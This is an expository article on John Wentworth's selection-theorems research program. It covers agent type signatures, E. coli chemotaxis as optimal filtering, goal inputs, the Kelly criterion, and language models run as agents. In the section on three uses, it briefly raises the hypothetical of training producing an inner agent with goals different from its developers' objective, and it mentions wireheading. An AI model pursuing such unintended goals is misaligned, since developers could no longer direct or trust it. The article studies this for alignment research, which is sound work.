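# Selection theorems: a research program for predicting the internal structure of AI systems

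## Where the program came from and what it is for

Developers of modern AI systems choose a neural network and a training objective, but they do not design the internal structure that training produces. A neural network is a large set of simple, connected calculations governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. The training objective is a score, such as the share of words predicted correctly or the points won in a game. A training procedure changes the parameters little by little to improve the score. The resulting system may play chess or write software, but developers cannot tell from the objective alone whether it contains a model of the world or anything that deserves to be called a goal.

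A selection theorem is a mathematical result that predicts what sort of internal structure a system will have if it has been selected for performing well in a broad class of environments. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want), named these results in 2021 and proposed a program to prove more of them.

### A small vocabulary

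Most of the terms come from economics and machine learning, and one example can illustrate nearly all of them. A program that steers a delivery robot through a town is an *agent* because it takes in observations and chooses actions. Its *environment* is whatever it acts on and learns about, here the streets, the traffic and the customers. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, for instance "if the bridge is closed, take the tunnel".

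A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number that measures how good it is. Suppose a parcel that arrives on time counts 10, a late one 4 and a lost one 0. *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, each weighted by its probability. A route that is on time in 70 percent of cases and late in the rest has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. A second route, on time in 90 percent of cases but with a 10 percent chance of losing the parcel, has an expected utility of 9.0. If no route does better than the second, a policy of always taking it is an *optimum*, and a policy of always taking the first has a *regret* of 0.8, the amount by which it falls short of the best achievable expected utility. Training usually finds a weaker kind of optimum, parameter settings that do better than similar settings but may not be the best overall.

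A *selection process* is anything that keeps or amplifies better-performing systems. A company that tests ten versions of the robot's program every week, scraps nine and makes small variations on the tenth is running one. Natural selection is another, and so is a market in which badly run firms go bankrupt. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error and makes that change. It has no population of rival systems, but it counts as selection because it moves toward systems that score well.

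### Bacteria, markets and networks

Wentworth came to the question from biology and economics. In Daniel Filan's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he recalled that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions. But their mathematical models of it are only equations for how the amounts of various molecules rise and fall.

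The bacterium's search for sugar shows the gap. Sugar concentration varies so little over the length of a single cell that any one measurement is mostly noise, so the cell tracks the concentration over time. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. An adaptation mechanism returns the sensor's signal to its baseline when the concentration stays high, so the signal reflects change rather than level. If a sugar cube is dropped into a tray of these cells, they soon converge on it. We naturally say that they want the sugar and are estimating where it is, but no one has a general method for deriving the "wanting" and the "estimating" from the chemistry. In an earlier post, *Embedded Agency*, Wentworth had asked which equations one would need to solve to recover a bacterium's world model and utility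 function from its physics. A computational biology professor he had worked with remarked that this was more or less the entire problem of biology.

He found a second version of the puzzle in markets. Traders cannot reliably extract free money from an efficient market, and according to well-known theorems, a system with that property should act like a single investor maximizing expected utility, but markets do not. Neural networks are the third version. People describe these huge systems of numbers, with some success, in terms of goals and beliefs, but here too the description is not tied to the system's internal workings.

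### Describing agents or designing one

Much of the earlier theoretical work on AI safety, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, started instead with the question of what properties a safe and very capable AI should have and how to build one. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, groups several such problems under the heading "Highly Reliable Agent Designs", including decision theory and how to reason under uncertainty about mathematical facts.

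Wentworth's 2019 post, *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, distinguishes designing agents from describing existing ones by what each tries to prove. A designer wants to prove that some system has a given set of desirable properties. Someone describing existing agents wants to prove that every system with certain properties must also have a particular form. The designer looks for the strongest properties available, even if most real agents lack them, while the describer can accept weak properties if they are realistic and cover many cases. Wentworth's example was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible degrees of belief to unproved mathematical statements with limited computing power. He called it a major step forward for design. It is little help in describing bacteria or cats, which probably don't contain logical inductors.

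He returned to the point in *The Plan*, an outline of his research priorities from late 2021, with an example of both camps looking at the same problem. MIRI had studied "tiling" agents, which build copies or successors of themselves. Wentworth saw this as a baseline model of evolution, in which one could let the copies differ slightly from the original, work out what follows, and check the answer against how evolution behaves. MIRI had set the problem up in terms of formal proof systems that prove things about their successors. That setup suits an AI that must keep its guarantees while rewriting itself, but nobody would choose it for studying evolution. But Wentworth granted in 2019 that the two kinds of theory overlap a great deal, and in *The Plan* that MIRI's researchers differed widely among themselves and had been moving toward his way of thinking. The distinction has persisted nonetheless.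 *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* divides the field along this line and treats Wentworth's work as the typical case of the descriptive branch.

In the interview, Filan asked why someone worried about powerful AI should study bacteria, since a very capable system might resemble an ideal agent much more than it resembles *E. coli*. Wentworth answered that an ideal agent is of interest mainly as the limit that real agents approach, humans more closely than bacteria and bacteria more closely than rocks. Finding the right mathematics for that limit requires clues from real agents, not a blind search through possible theorems. When a real agent doesn't fit the theory, as markets didn't, the theory is probably wrong somewhere. A theory drawn from many kinds of system is also more likely to still apply when the methods of building AI change.

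The reply assumes that bacteria, markets and trained networks approach the same limit, or at least limits with much in common. In 2021 the evidence for this was suggestive at most. Wentworth's main reason was that several existing theorems seemed to him to support similar conclusions, though he added that they had gaps.

### The three posts of 2021

He set out the program in three posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this field publicly discusses its ideas. The site's *Selection Theorems* index dates the posts to September 28, September 30 and October 1, 2021.

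The first, Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021), opens with the question "What's the type signature of an agent?" In programming, a type signature specifies the kinds of input a piece of code takes and the kind of output it returns. Wentworth extended the term to cover an agent's parts, what passes between them, and how they relate to the underlying physical or computational system. A selection theorem is a result about which type signatures selection will favor. The second post, *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, recasts known results in this form. One is the Kelly criterion from betting theory. Among gamblers who repeatedly stake part of their wealth on independent bets, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth achieve the fastest long-run growth, so they are the ones we should expect to find after a while. The third, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, lists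 conjectures on questions such as whether selected systems divide into modules and what their goals are about.

All three posts were meant to recruit researchers. Wentworth thought the program had many separate entry points, so researchers could work in parallel without duplicating one another, and newcomers could contribute without first reading the whole alignment literature. The first post therefore gives a good deal of advice on how to find theorems. One suggestion is to take an observation from one field and try to generalize it. For example, organisms that stay in one place do not usually develop brains, and a researcher could ask whether that can be turned into a theorem about agents.

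Wentworth did not take the question further. Most of the work in answering it would be finding definitions of "fixed in one place" and "brain" that still pick out the right things when applied to a trading firm or a neural network. Being fixed in one place might mean that the agent has few actions available, or that its best action hardly depends on what is happening elsewhere. A brain might be a part that gathers information from many sources and uses it to choose among actions. Brains take a lot of energy to run, so the selection process would have to penalize machinery. One could then try to prove that selection removes the machinery where information changes the best action too little to outweigh that penalty. The theorem would also have to replace the word "usually" with a statement of which exceptions it permits.

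The post also makes more modest suggestions. A researcher can apply an existing theorem to a real system under selection, see what goes wrong and repair the theorem, which is how Wentworth says he arrived at his work on markets. A researcher can also simply test whether a theorem holds in a real system. Wentworth thought such tests "most useful" when the theorem fails.

### Three uses

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, wrote in a draft summary of the first post for the *Alignment Newsletter* that selection theorems are useful because they identify likely properties of the agents we build. Wentworth replied under the post that this was only part of it and named three uses, listed below. He expected the first to matter most, followed by the third, though he said the order depended on which parts of alignment prove hardest and how advanced AI comes about.

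The first concerns human values. Designers of an AI system meant to learn what humans value need some idea of what kind of thing a human value is. Economists would usually say it is a utility function, but Wentworth thought this was wrong for humans. Asking people what they value does not answer the question either. Wentworth told Filan that someone who names kale salad as a favorite food may be reporting what sounds good to others rather than what they enjoy eating. Natural selection produced human psychology, so a theorem about what natural selection favors might show what form human values take.

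Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that one needs to discover any such form, and suggested modeling people with whichever kind of belief suits the purpose. Wentworth answered that the system being modeled may not fit the kind of belief chosen. Suppose a predictor gives two likely arrival times for a bus, five past and twenty-five past the hour, and someone reduces these to a single best estimate with a margin of error. The estimate would be the average, a quarter past, when the bus will almost certainly not come. The example shows that some descriptions mislead, but not that one description of human values is right for every purpose.

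The second use is in design, where developers want to know whether their intended architecture will survive training. Steiner pointed out that a programmer can label some parameters "world model" and others "preferences", but if training rewards only accurate output, what the parameters end up encoding may not match the labels. Developers could use a theorem about which structures selection favors to judge which labels have a chance of staying accurate.

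The third use concerns agents that nobody meant to create. Rewarding a system for good performance during training might produce an agent inside it that pursues goals different from the objective the developers chose. Researchers call the problem of preventing this *inner alignment*, and the problem of choosing the right objective *outer alignment*. Selection theorems might show under what conditions such agents arise and what internal structure they would have.

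### Shah's question

In the first post, Wentworth wrote that he expected good enough theorems to take researchers "most of the way" through the hardest problems in alignment. Shah asked how they would do so. He could imagine a theorem showing that ordinary training produces aligned systems anyway, which would leave little to solve. But if ordinary training doesn't produce aligned systems, he did not see how a theorem about what selection produces would quickly lead to a solution.

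Wentworth's answer was mostly about human values. Shah had written a series of posts on how an AI might learn them, and Wentworth took the main lesson of its most ambitious part to be that the task needs more assumptions than anyone has. Selection theorems could supply well-grounded ones. They might also indicate how precisely any simple description of human values can be expected to hold. The rest of his answer was about unintended agents. Theorems could identify which selection pressures tend to produce such agents, and with what goals and world models, and could guide a direct search for them inside a trained network. Wentworth thought the main obstacle to work on inner alignment was the lack of a reliable way to do this search, since researchers did not yet know what sort of object to look for.

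This only partly answers Shah's question. In both parts of the answer, the theorem needs other work to produce a safer system, either a method that learns values once their form is known or tools that can find a described structure among billions of parameters. Whether that amounts to "most of the way" depends on whether the missing concepts are the hard part, as Wentworth believed. Shah revised his summary to say that selection theorems could help with learning human values and with foreseeing agents built by accident. He remained more interested in studying particular routes to advanced AI than in studying abstract models of agents, but he thought the program was more useful than other alignment research he had seen proposed.

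### Fundamental theorems

Wentworth wrote in the first post that, in the near term, each theorem would probably address only one aspect of agents, such as the form of their goals. In the long run, he expected most of the core ideas to merge into a small number of "Fundamental Theorems of Agency", perhaps even one.

Wentworth told Filan that he was looking for unity because concepts such as agency, optimization and world model have to be worked out together. Newton could not work out force, mass and acceleration one at a time. He knew he had the right concepts when a simple relation, force equals mass times acceleration, held among them. Wentworth hoped to find similar relations between the parts of an agent. He thought the program could be useful even without them, because a collection of partial theorems would rule out many of the forms an agent might take if their assumptions were general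 and realistic enough.

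## The type signature of an agent

In programming, functions that add 3 to a number, double it, or subtract 17 from it all have the type signature number → number. A function that counts the letters in a word has the signature word → number. A signature narrows down what a function can be but doesn't identify it, because different functions can share the same signature. The examples come from *What are "type signatures"?*, an introductory article on how the idea is used in AI alignment.

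Wentworth divided the type signature of an agent into three questions:

- Representation: what are the agent's high-level components, and what data structure can represent each of them?
- Interfaces: what passes between the components, and between them and the environment?
- Embedding: how does this abstract description relate to the low-level system that implements the agent?

The delivery robot's representation of the town's layout might be a list of streets or a table of travel times. The route planner's interface consists of two inputs, the layout and an address, and one output, a list of turns. The embedding specifies which parts of the robot's memory hold the layout.

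A selection theorem usually assumes some parts of an agent's type signature and derives others. Coherence theorems, for example, derive a utility function and a probability distribution, but they assume that the agent interacts with its environment only through a fixed set of bets. They also establish very little about how the utility function and probability distribution are embedded in the agent, because they show only that it chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, whatever happens inside it.

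### A bacterium's model and goal

*E. coli* has been Wentworth's test case since at least *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment* (2018). In a comment under the third post of 2021, he returned to the question of its world model and utility function, and warned that some answers would be trivial. One trivial answer is to assign a utility of 1 to whatever the cell actually does at each moment and 0 to anything else. The cell maximizes this function perfectly, but the later forum post *Consequentialists* points out that a rock also maximizes a function defined this way. Another trivial answer is to call the cell's entire chemical state its "model" of its surroundings. Wentworth wanted to know in what sense *E. coli* approximates an expected utility maximizer and a rock doesn't.

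For the model, at least, there is a better answer. Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, worked out the best possible way for a cell to judge from noisy readings whether it is swimming up or down a sugar gradient. They simplified the problem to a cell that moves along a line at constant speed and reverses direction at random. Let Z be the probability, given all the readings so far, that the cell is swimming down the gradient. The optimal rule for updating Z is

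dZ/dt = −R(Z − p̄) + K · Z(1 − Z) · dY/dt

Here Y is the noisy sensor signal, defined to fall as the sugar concentration rises. The term with R pulls Z back toward p̄, the probability of swimming down that the cell would assign with no readings, and pulls faster if the cell changes direction often. The term with K revises Z in response to new readings, and K is larger when the signal is strong compared with the noise.

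Nakamura and Kobayashi compared this rule with a standard chemical model of the cell. In that model, active receptors send a signal that makes the cell tumble. A rise in sugar lowers the share of receptors that are active, and the cell's adaptation mechanism then slowly returns that share to its baseline by attaching small chemical tags called methyl groups. If noise is ignored, the two sets of equations are equivalent. The share of active receptors corresponds to Z, and the amount of methylation corresponds to the part of the calculation that carries the prediction forward.

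The chemical model does not specify how the speed of methylation depends on receptor activity, so biologists have to measure it. The optimal rule predicts the shape of that curve, with two adjustable numbers. Nakamura and Kobayashi fitted the predicted curve to earlier measurements and found close agreement, including a sharp drop near full activity. The fitted value of p̄ was about 0.28, which corresponds to an expectation of swimming up the gradient 72 percent of the time.

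R fits much less well. The chemical measurements put it at about 0.03 per second, but observed tumbling rates imply a best value between roughly 0.3 and 1. Nakamura and Kobayashi suggest that cells may tumble less in the wild than in laboratory liquids, that evolution may have optimized the network's structure but not its exact settings, or that their estimate of how strongly receptors act together was too low. The last explanation probably isn't enough alone, because even the highest estimate they cite, 20 instead of 6, would raise R only to about 0.11.

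We can now fill in most of the cell's type signature. Its model is just a running estimate of the direction in which it is swimming. The estimate's inputs are sugar readings, and its output is a probability sent to the motors, which run or tumble. Receptors and methyl groups implement this calculation, whereas a rock has no parts that correspond to one.

The goal is harder to find, because nothing in the equation makes moving toward sugar better than moving away. If the receptors were wired to the motors in reverse, the same estimate would carry the cell away from the sugar. The cell's "preference" for sugar seems to lie entirely in that wiring. The estimate also assumes fixed rates of turning, whatever the cell does, so it doesn't predict what would happen if the cell ran or tumbled.

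### (A → B) → A

Many people would expect an agent to make that kind of prediction. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a type signature based on it in his 2018 post *(A → B) → A*. A stands for the agent's possible actions and B for their outcomes. A → B is a model, a function that takes an action and returns the outcome it would cause. The whole agent takes such a model and returns an action.

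A simplified bacterium has two actions, run and tumble, and two outcomes, more sugar and less sugar. Each action can lead to either outcome, so there are four possible models. An agent of Garrabrant's type assigns an action to each model, so there are sixteen possible agents. Four of them choose the action that leads to more sugar whenever only one does, and differ only in what they do when both actions lead to the same outcome. Another four seek less sugar. Two ignore the model, one always running and the other always tumbling. All sixteen have the signature (A → B) → A, so the signature alone does not even guarantee that an agent uses its model.

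With four models and only two actions, some models must also lead to the same action. Garrabrant showed that this holds in general if there is more than one possible outcome, so every such agent discards some of what its model contains. One example is argmax, which takes a function that scores each option and returns an option with the highest score. Garrabrant thought gradient descent looked similar, since it takes information about how small changes in the parameters affect the error and returns a change.

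Wentworth also read the arrows as causes, so that an action happens because it would lead to a certain outcome. This isn't circular, because the cause is the agent's model, which exists before the action. As he put it, the action depends on a model of later events and not on the events themselves. A cell's swimming is therefore not caused by the sugar it will reach later. Similarly, if the robot's map has a bridge that fell down last week, the robot still sets off for the bridge because the map predicts that it can cross the river there, although it will find that it can't.

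The robot's behavior on an ordinary day would not show whether it has this structure, because a simpler robot that always takes the bridge would follow the same route. To tell the two apart, one has to change the model, for example by marking the bridge as closed on the map, and see whether the route changes.

This test is hard to apply to *E. coli*, and the result depends on how one reads the signature. The forum post *riffing on the agent type* distinguishes a stronger reading, in which an agent takes in a belief about how actions lead to outcomes, from a weaker one, in which it simply tends to act differently when the real relation between actions and outcomes is different. *E. coli* fits the weaker reading because it would swim the other way if the gradient were reversed. It probably doesn't fit the stronger one, since the only model anyone has found in it is an estimate of direction.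 A later section discusses the separate hypothesis that selection favors an internal model along with a search over actions.

Wentworth considered the signature the right basic setup but noted that it leaves out a lot, including what kinds of things the actions and outcomes are. It also leaves out observations, so it does not explain how the agent acquires or corrects its model. *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant's survey of the obstacles facing agents that are part of the world they act on, raises a deeper difficulty. A real agent never receives its environment as a function from actions to outcomes. It has to build a model of a world that includes itself, and the model must be small enough to fit inside that world.

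The embedding question therefore remains open. In *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models* (2020), Wentworth asked how agents can be built from parts that are not agents. In 2021 he conjectured that some pieces of the physical world have (A → B) → A as their natural summary. Describing such a piece as an agent would capture nearly everything about it that affects distant parts of the world. For example, someone predicting where a million bacteria will be in an hour needs to know where the sugar is, but can ignore almost all of the chemistry.

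### What a goal is about

A goal also has a type signature. It takes an input and returns a ranking or a score. Wentworth was surprised by how little attention economists and AI researchers paid to the input. Coherence theorems justify a utility function only over outcomes the agent can bet on. But researchers who cite these theorems routinely use utility functions over complete states of the world or entire histories, on which no agent could place all the necessary bets.

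Edouard Harris, a commenter, asked why this was a problem, since one can always describe an agent as choosing among lotteries over states of the world. Wentworth replied that the probabilities in those lotteries then have to come from somewhere other than the theorem. With stocks, however, one can infer the probabilities the market assigns to future prices from the prices of options, which are contracts that pay out depending on a stock's future price. Many coherence theorems similarly recover an agent's probabilities from the trade-offs it accepts, but this only works for things the agent can trade off.

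In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Evan Hubinger and Mark Xu classified goals by whether their inputs are the environment, the agent's observations, its internal states or its actions. They assumed a sharp boundary between agent and environment, though they acknowledged that no such boundary exists. The table adds the inputs Wentworth discussed and gives an *E. coli* version of each.

| Input to the goal | What *E. coli* would be pursuing |
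|---|---|
| Outcomes of available bets | The better result of each gamble between running and tumbling |
| States of the world | Sugar in the surrounding water |
| Histories of the world | A steady climb toward the sugar |
| Observations | Receptor readings that indicate sugar |
| Internal states | A low level of receptor activity |
| Actions | Long runs |
| Variables in the agent's own model | Swimming up the gradient |

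In ordinary circumstances, goals about the state of the world, the agent's observations, and its internal states would produce roughly the same behavior. The behavior differs when the agent can achieve one kind of goal without another. Suppose Alice can enter a perfect virtual reality in which everything she sees is wonderful. If her goal is about the state of the world, she should refuse, because her friends outside would be no better off. If it is about her observations, she should accept. An agent whose goal is about its internal states might skip the virtual reality and put wires in its brain to produce those states directly.

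Hubinger and Xu show that Alice's refusal leaves open what her goal is about. The claim that she cares only about observations, and intensely dislikes the observation of entering a virtual reality, explains her behavior equally well but requires a special exception. They therefore suggest choosing the simplest description, though some systems have no single simplest one. For example, each reading of a thermostat's sensor corresponds to exactly one internal state, so a goal about readings and a goal about internal states are equally simple.

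Behavior occasionally rules out a kind of goal. Hubinger and Xu imagine a world that contains only a switch, and an agent that flips it at every opportunity. If the agent preferred one position, it would leave the switch there, so its goal cannot be purely about the switch's position. A commenter pointed out that an agent indifferent to everything could also keep flipping it, so the argument needs an assumption excluding ties, as was conceded in reply. A goal about histories would also fit the behavior, since the agent might value a history full of flips.

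The bacterium's goal is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose an experimenter adds a chemical that the bacteria cannot digest but that their receptors cannot distinguish from sugar. The bacteria would gather around it. This would not show that their goal is about sensor readings, because an agent that cares about real sugar would do the same if it didn't know its sensors could be fooled.

This is a serious problem for selection theorems, because selection usually rewards behavior. Hubinger and Xu note that many different agents are optimal for any given reward, and they expect the one training produces to depend on which solutions the procedure tends to find. A theorem about what an agent's goals refer to would need to make assumptions about those tendencies, or consider environments varied enough to distinguish the candidates. Wentworth expects the inputs to human goals to be variables in people's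 own world models, such as whether a friend is happy, which nobody observes directly. He hopes to prove that evolved agents tend to care about natural abstractions, the summaries of the world that many different learners would arrive at.

### Several descriptions of one system

If the same behavior fits several goals, there may be no fact about which is correct. Charlie Steiner's suggestion to model people with whichever kind of belief suits the purpose rests on a view like this. He imagined one researcher who wants a ranking of a person's possible actions, and another who wants a utility function and the world model it belongs to. How would a selection theorem settle their disagreement?

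Wentworth answered that both researchers should use the form suggested by the theorems for their internal calculations. Each could then compute the output they need from it, and the second researcher could also work out where a utility function stops being a good approximation. Steiner still expected people to choose a form by asking directly what they need it to do, such as comparing two models' ratings of the same future. Wentworth objected that the system may not fit that form, as in his example of giving a single best estimate for a bus with two likely arrival times.

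Steiner's position resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Hallgren (2026) defends this idea in *taxonomy of agents*, arguing that features such as memory are compressed descriptions of a system's behavior, and that people choose them for how well they predict in a particular context. *a phylogeny of agents* applies this to a fully automated company made up of many AI systems. One can describe the company as a market, as a system that predicts its inputs or as a single utility maximizer, and it may count as aligned under one description and misaligned under another.

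The bacterium example partly supports both sides. Nakamura and Kobayashi's description predicted the shape of a curve that biologists had measured independently, so it could have failed. The cell therefore does constrain how one can usefully describe it. But the chemical description is mathematically equivalent and doesn't use probabilities. The probabilistic description is useful because it explains why the curve has that shape.

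Wentworth also had a reason to expect few good descriptions at any given level of detail. The usual equations for a fluid track the average density and momentum in each small region, and those quantities are enough to predict their own future values. If one adds another statistic, such as how unevenly the molecules' speeds are distributed, predicting it may require still more statistics. He expects descriptions of humans as agents to be self-contained in the same way. If so, Steiner could still use different models for different purposes, but he would have far fewer good ones to choose from. No one has shown that human values have such a description.

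### Agents or artifacts

In a review posted under Wentworth's first post, DragonGod, a forum user who otherwise admired the program, argued that "agent" is too narrow a category for the program to study. Language models trained only to predict text are powerful, but they don't fit the usual picture of an agent. One can also describe a calculator as an agent, but this doesn't help predict what it will do.

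DragonGod proposed replacing "agent" with "artifact", meaning anything produced by an optimization process. Examples include human brains, trained networks, sorting algorithms, and the number 1.41421356237, which a standard numerical method produces as an approximation to the square root of 2. *Constructor theorems* would derive what kind of artifact results from optimizing for a given objective, and *artifact theorems* would derive what objectives could have produced a given kind of artifact.

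The model for such results was a theorem about sorting. In the worst case, any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as n log n, because the comparisons must distinguish all n! possible orderings. The theorem holds for every computer and every programming language, and DragonGod hoped for safety guarantees that would likewise hold however developers build an AI system. But the sorting theorem is strong because it concerns a precisely defined task. A theorem that has to cover both a brain and a decimal number can establish little about goals or world models, so constructor theorems would need to restrict the objective considerably to establish much about either.

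A text predictor on its own has a simple signature, from a piece of text to probabilities for what comes next. Companies now widely run language models as agents by surrounding them with other software. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the software gives the model a user's goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the record, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it. The software also controls permissions, memory and what happens after an error.

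This weakens DragonGod's objection, because such a system does take observations and choose actions. It also makes the three questions easier in one respect, since programmers wrote the interfaces between the model and the software and can read everything that passes through them. They still can't directly read what the model represents internally, and its written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its action.

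A selection theorem about these agents must specify what was selected. Training on text selects a model for good prediction, and the model becomes part of an agent only when someone adds the software. If developers then train the model on tasks it performs through that software, they select it for acting successfully within the combined system. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also reports that small changes to the software, such as the format of its prompts, can substantially change how the same model behaves. Developers who try several versions of the software and keep the one that works best are therefore running a second selection process, this time on the software, which training does not change.

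## What makes a result a selection theorem

Wentworth noted in the first post that a selection theorem "need not directly talk about selection". It may describe only the best possible systems, or most of the good ones, and leave readers to infer that selection will produce them. That inference can be wrong even if the mathematics is correct.

### The argument in full

1. The systems operate in environments of a specified class.
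2. Some criterion measures how well each system performs there.
3. Any system that lacks structure X performs worse than some alternative.
4. The selection process can reach the better systems.
5. The pressure in their favor is strong enough to outweigh chance and competing pressures.
6. Therefore, the systems that selection produces will have structure X.

Suppose someone proves that for any delivery robot without a stored map, there is a robot with a map that delivers faster on average. This establishes premise 3, with towns as the environments and delivery time as the criterion. The company may still never end up with a robot that has a map. If it only makes small changes to its current program, and a partial map slows the robot down, it will reject each partial version and never reach a working one. Or the map might save two seconds a day while traffic changes delivery times by several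 minutes. A week of testing would then give the company little reason to prefer the map, and the cost of extra memory might decide its choice.

The structure that gets selected also depends on the class of environments. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introductory article, describes a cleaning robot whose only model of a room is what its camera currently shows. If someone holds a photograph of another room in front of the camera, the robot behaves as if it were in that room. A developer who tests for this will prefer robots that remember their surroundings. But an agent that plays Pac-Man can do well with only the current image, because the screen shows everything it needs.

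Premise 3 implies only that for every system without X, there is a better one. A system with X can still do worse than one without it. For example, a robot with a badly wrong map may be slower than one with no map. A selection process that compares only a few candidates, or stops at the first acceptable one, can therefore keep a system without X even though a better one exists.

### What most theorems leave out

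Most existing results prove only premise 3. Coherence theorems, for example, show that under certain assumptions, any strategy not equivalent to maximizing expected utility is dominated by another. In a comment on Wentworth's first post, Shah explained that one still has to combine the theorem with something that selects for "good" agents, such as evolution removing animals that waste resources.

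Wentworth considered that inference valid, although its conclusion is false for humans, who don't have a utility function. He attributed this to the theorems' hidden assumptions, which he thought were too strong to apply to people. But the prediction could also have failed because evolution does not reliably reach non-dominated strategies. A later section describes cases in which natural selection misses the optimum.

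Newer results have the same gap, but they make it easier to close. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent with low average regret on certain prediction tasks must keep certain information in memory. Suppose two journeys bring the robot to the same street corner, but the bridge ahead is probably open after one and probably closed after the other. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the journeys, the robot will make the same bet about the bridge in both cases and often be wrong in one of them. The proof starts from the agent's performance and makes no assumption about how the agent was trained. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines what an agent must encode to succeed across environments that differ in some hidden factor, and it similarly proposes no learning algorithm.

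A theorem about exactly optimal agents applies only if selection finds the exact optimum, which is hard to show. Low regret is a more modest requirement, and researchers can sometimes check it directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) justifies assuming a level of competence on the grounds that competence can be measured. For a finished system, a good enough test result can replace premises 4 and 5, since it no longer matters how the system came to perform well. But the theorem's conclusion then covers only what the tests cover. As Nayebi points out, no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks never test. Predicting what next year's training will produce also still requires an argument about the training.

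In the review under Wentworth's first post, DragonGod considered it a strength that these theorems leave out the selection process. On this view, two processes are interchangeable if they have the same objective, the same set of possible systems and the same optimization power. With unlimited optimization, only the first two matter. Leaving out the process makes theorems easier to prove, but gradient descent and natural selection both move in small steps from their current position. As a result, two processes could be equally good at finding high-scoring systems and still produce ones with different internal structures.

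### The Kelly criterion

The mathematics of the Kelly criterion includes selection. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and can bet on them repeatedly. Suppose each tip is right with probability 0.6 and the bets are at even odds, so a winning bet earns the amount staked.

Staking everything on each bet maximizes expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 1.2 per bet and reaches about 38 times the starting amount after 20 bets. But this average comes entirely from a 1-in-27,000 chance of winning all 20 bets and becoming about a million times richer, because a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing.

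Kelly considered a gambler who stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth instead. Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, a gambler who started with V₀ has

V = V₀ × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by the number of bets gives an average growth rate per bet. Over many bets the share of wins approaches 0.6 and the share of losses 0.4, so the growth rate approaches

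g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

| Stake | Growth rate per bet | $100 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ +0.020 | $749 |
| 50% | 0.6 ln 1.5 + 0.4 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.034 | $3.34 |
| 100% | minus infinity (ruin at the first loss) | $0 |

The slope of g, 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero at f = 0.2, so this is the best stake. With even odds, the best fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Above a stake of about 39 percent, the gambler's wealth shrinks in the long run even though every bet is favorable.

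Kelly showed that a gambler using the best fraction will, with probability one, "eventually get ahead and stay ahead" of a gambler using any other fixed fraction. If gamblers in a crowd start out staking different fractions, those staking 20 percent will in time hold almost all the money. Wealth both measures performance and determines how much each strategy can bet in the next round, so the selection pressure follows from the setup. The theorem does not explain where strategies come from, so this outcome requires someone in the crowd to be staking 20 percent already.

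Selection pressure can also be slow. If one gambler stakes 20 percent and another 10 percent on the same hundred bets, the one staking 10 percent will still be ahead at the end about three times in ten.

People don't necessarily find the best stake on their own. Lynn's *The Kelly Criterion* describes an experiment in which Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave $25 each to 61 people with financial and quantitative training. The participants had half an hour to bet on a coin that came up heads 60 percent of the time, and they could win up to $250. Lynn estimates that about 95 percent of them would have reached the maximum by following Kelly's rule. Only 21 percent reached it, and 28 percent lost everything, so half an hour of betting eliminated more than a quarter of the participants' strategies.

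### When the assumptions fail

Kelly's result assumes that the bets are independent and go on indefinitely, and that the gambler reinvests the winnings and can choose how much to stake. Kelly also considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. His winnings add up instead of multiplying, so the logarithm doesn't matter, and in the long run he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently.

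Kelly conceded that if the game ends after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. A short game also changes which strategies selection favors. Suppose a firm lets many traders make three bets each, on separate coins, and promotes the richest. About 22 percent of the traders who stake everything will win all three bets and end with eight times their starting money. A trader who stakes 20 percent can end with at most 1.73 times the starting amount, so the firm will very likely promote someone whose strategy leads to ruin.

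The independence assumption matters less. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, dropped it and placed no restrictions on how the market behaves. They proved that an investor still achieves the best long-run growth by maximizing, in each period, the expected logarithm of the return given everything known so far. The best stake may change from one period to the next. Their result also goes beyond Kelly's comparison, which covered only gamblers who always bet the same fraction of their money.

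None of this shows that anyone ought to bet this way. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) lists extremely large bets among the strategy's bad properties. For example, someone following the rule with a 95 percent chance of winning at even odds would stake 90 percent of their wealth. A sensible person might refuse to bet that much, even knowing that those who follow the rule will end up with most of the money.

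### Broad and robust optima

Most existing theorems are about exact optima, but Wentworth expected the most important results to come from studying broad and robust ones. An optimum is broad if the solution still performs well when its parameters change slightly, and robust if it still performs well when the environment does.

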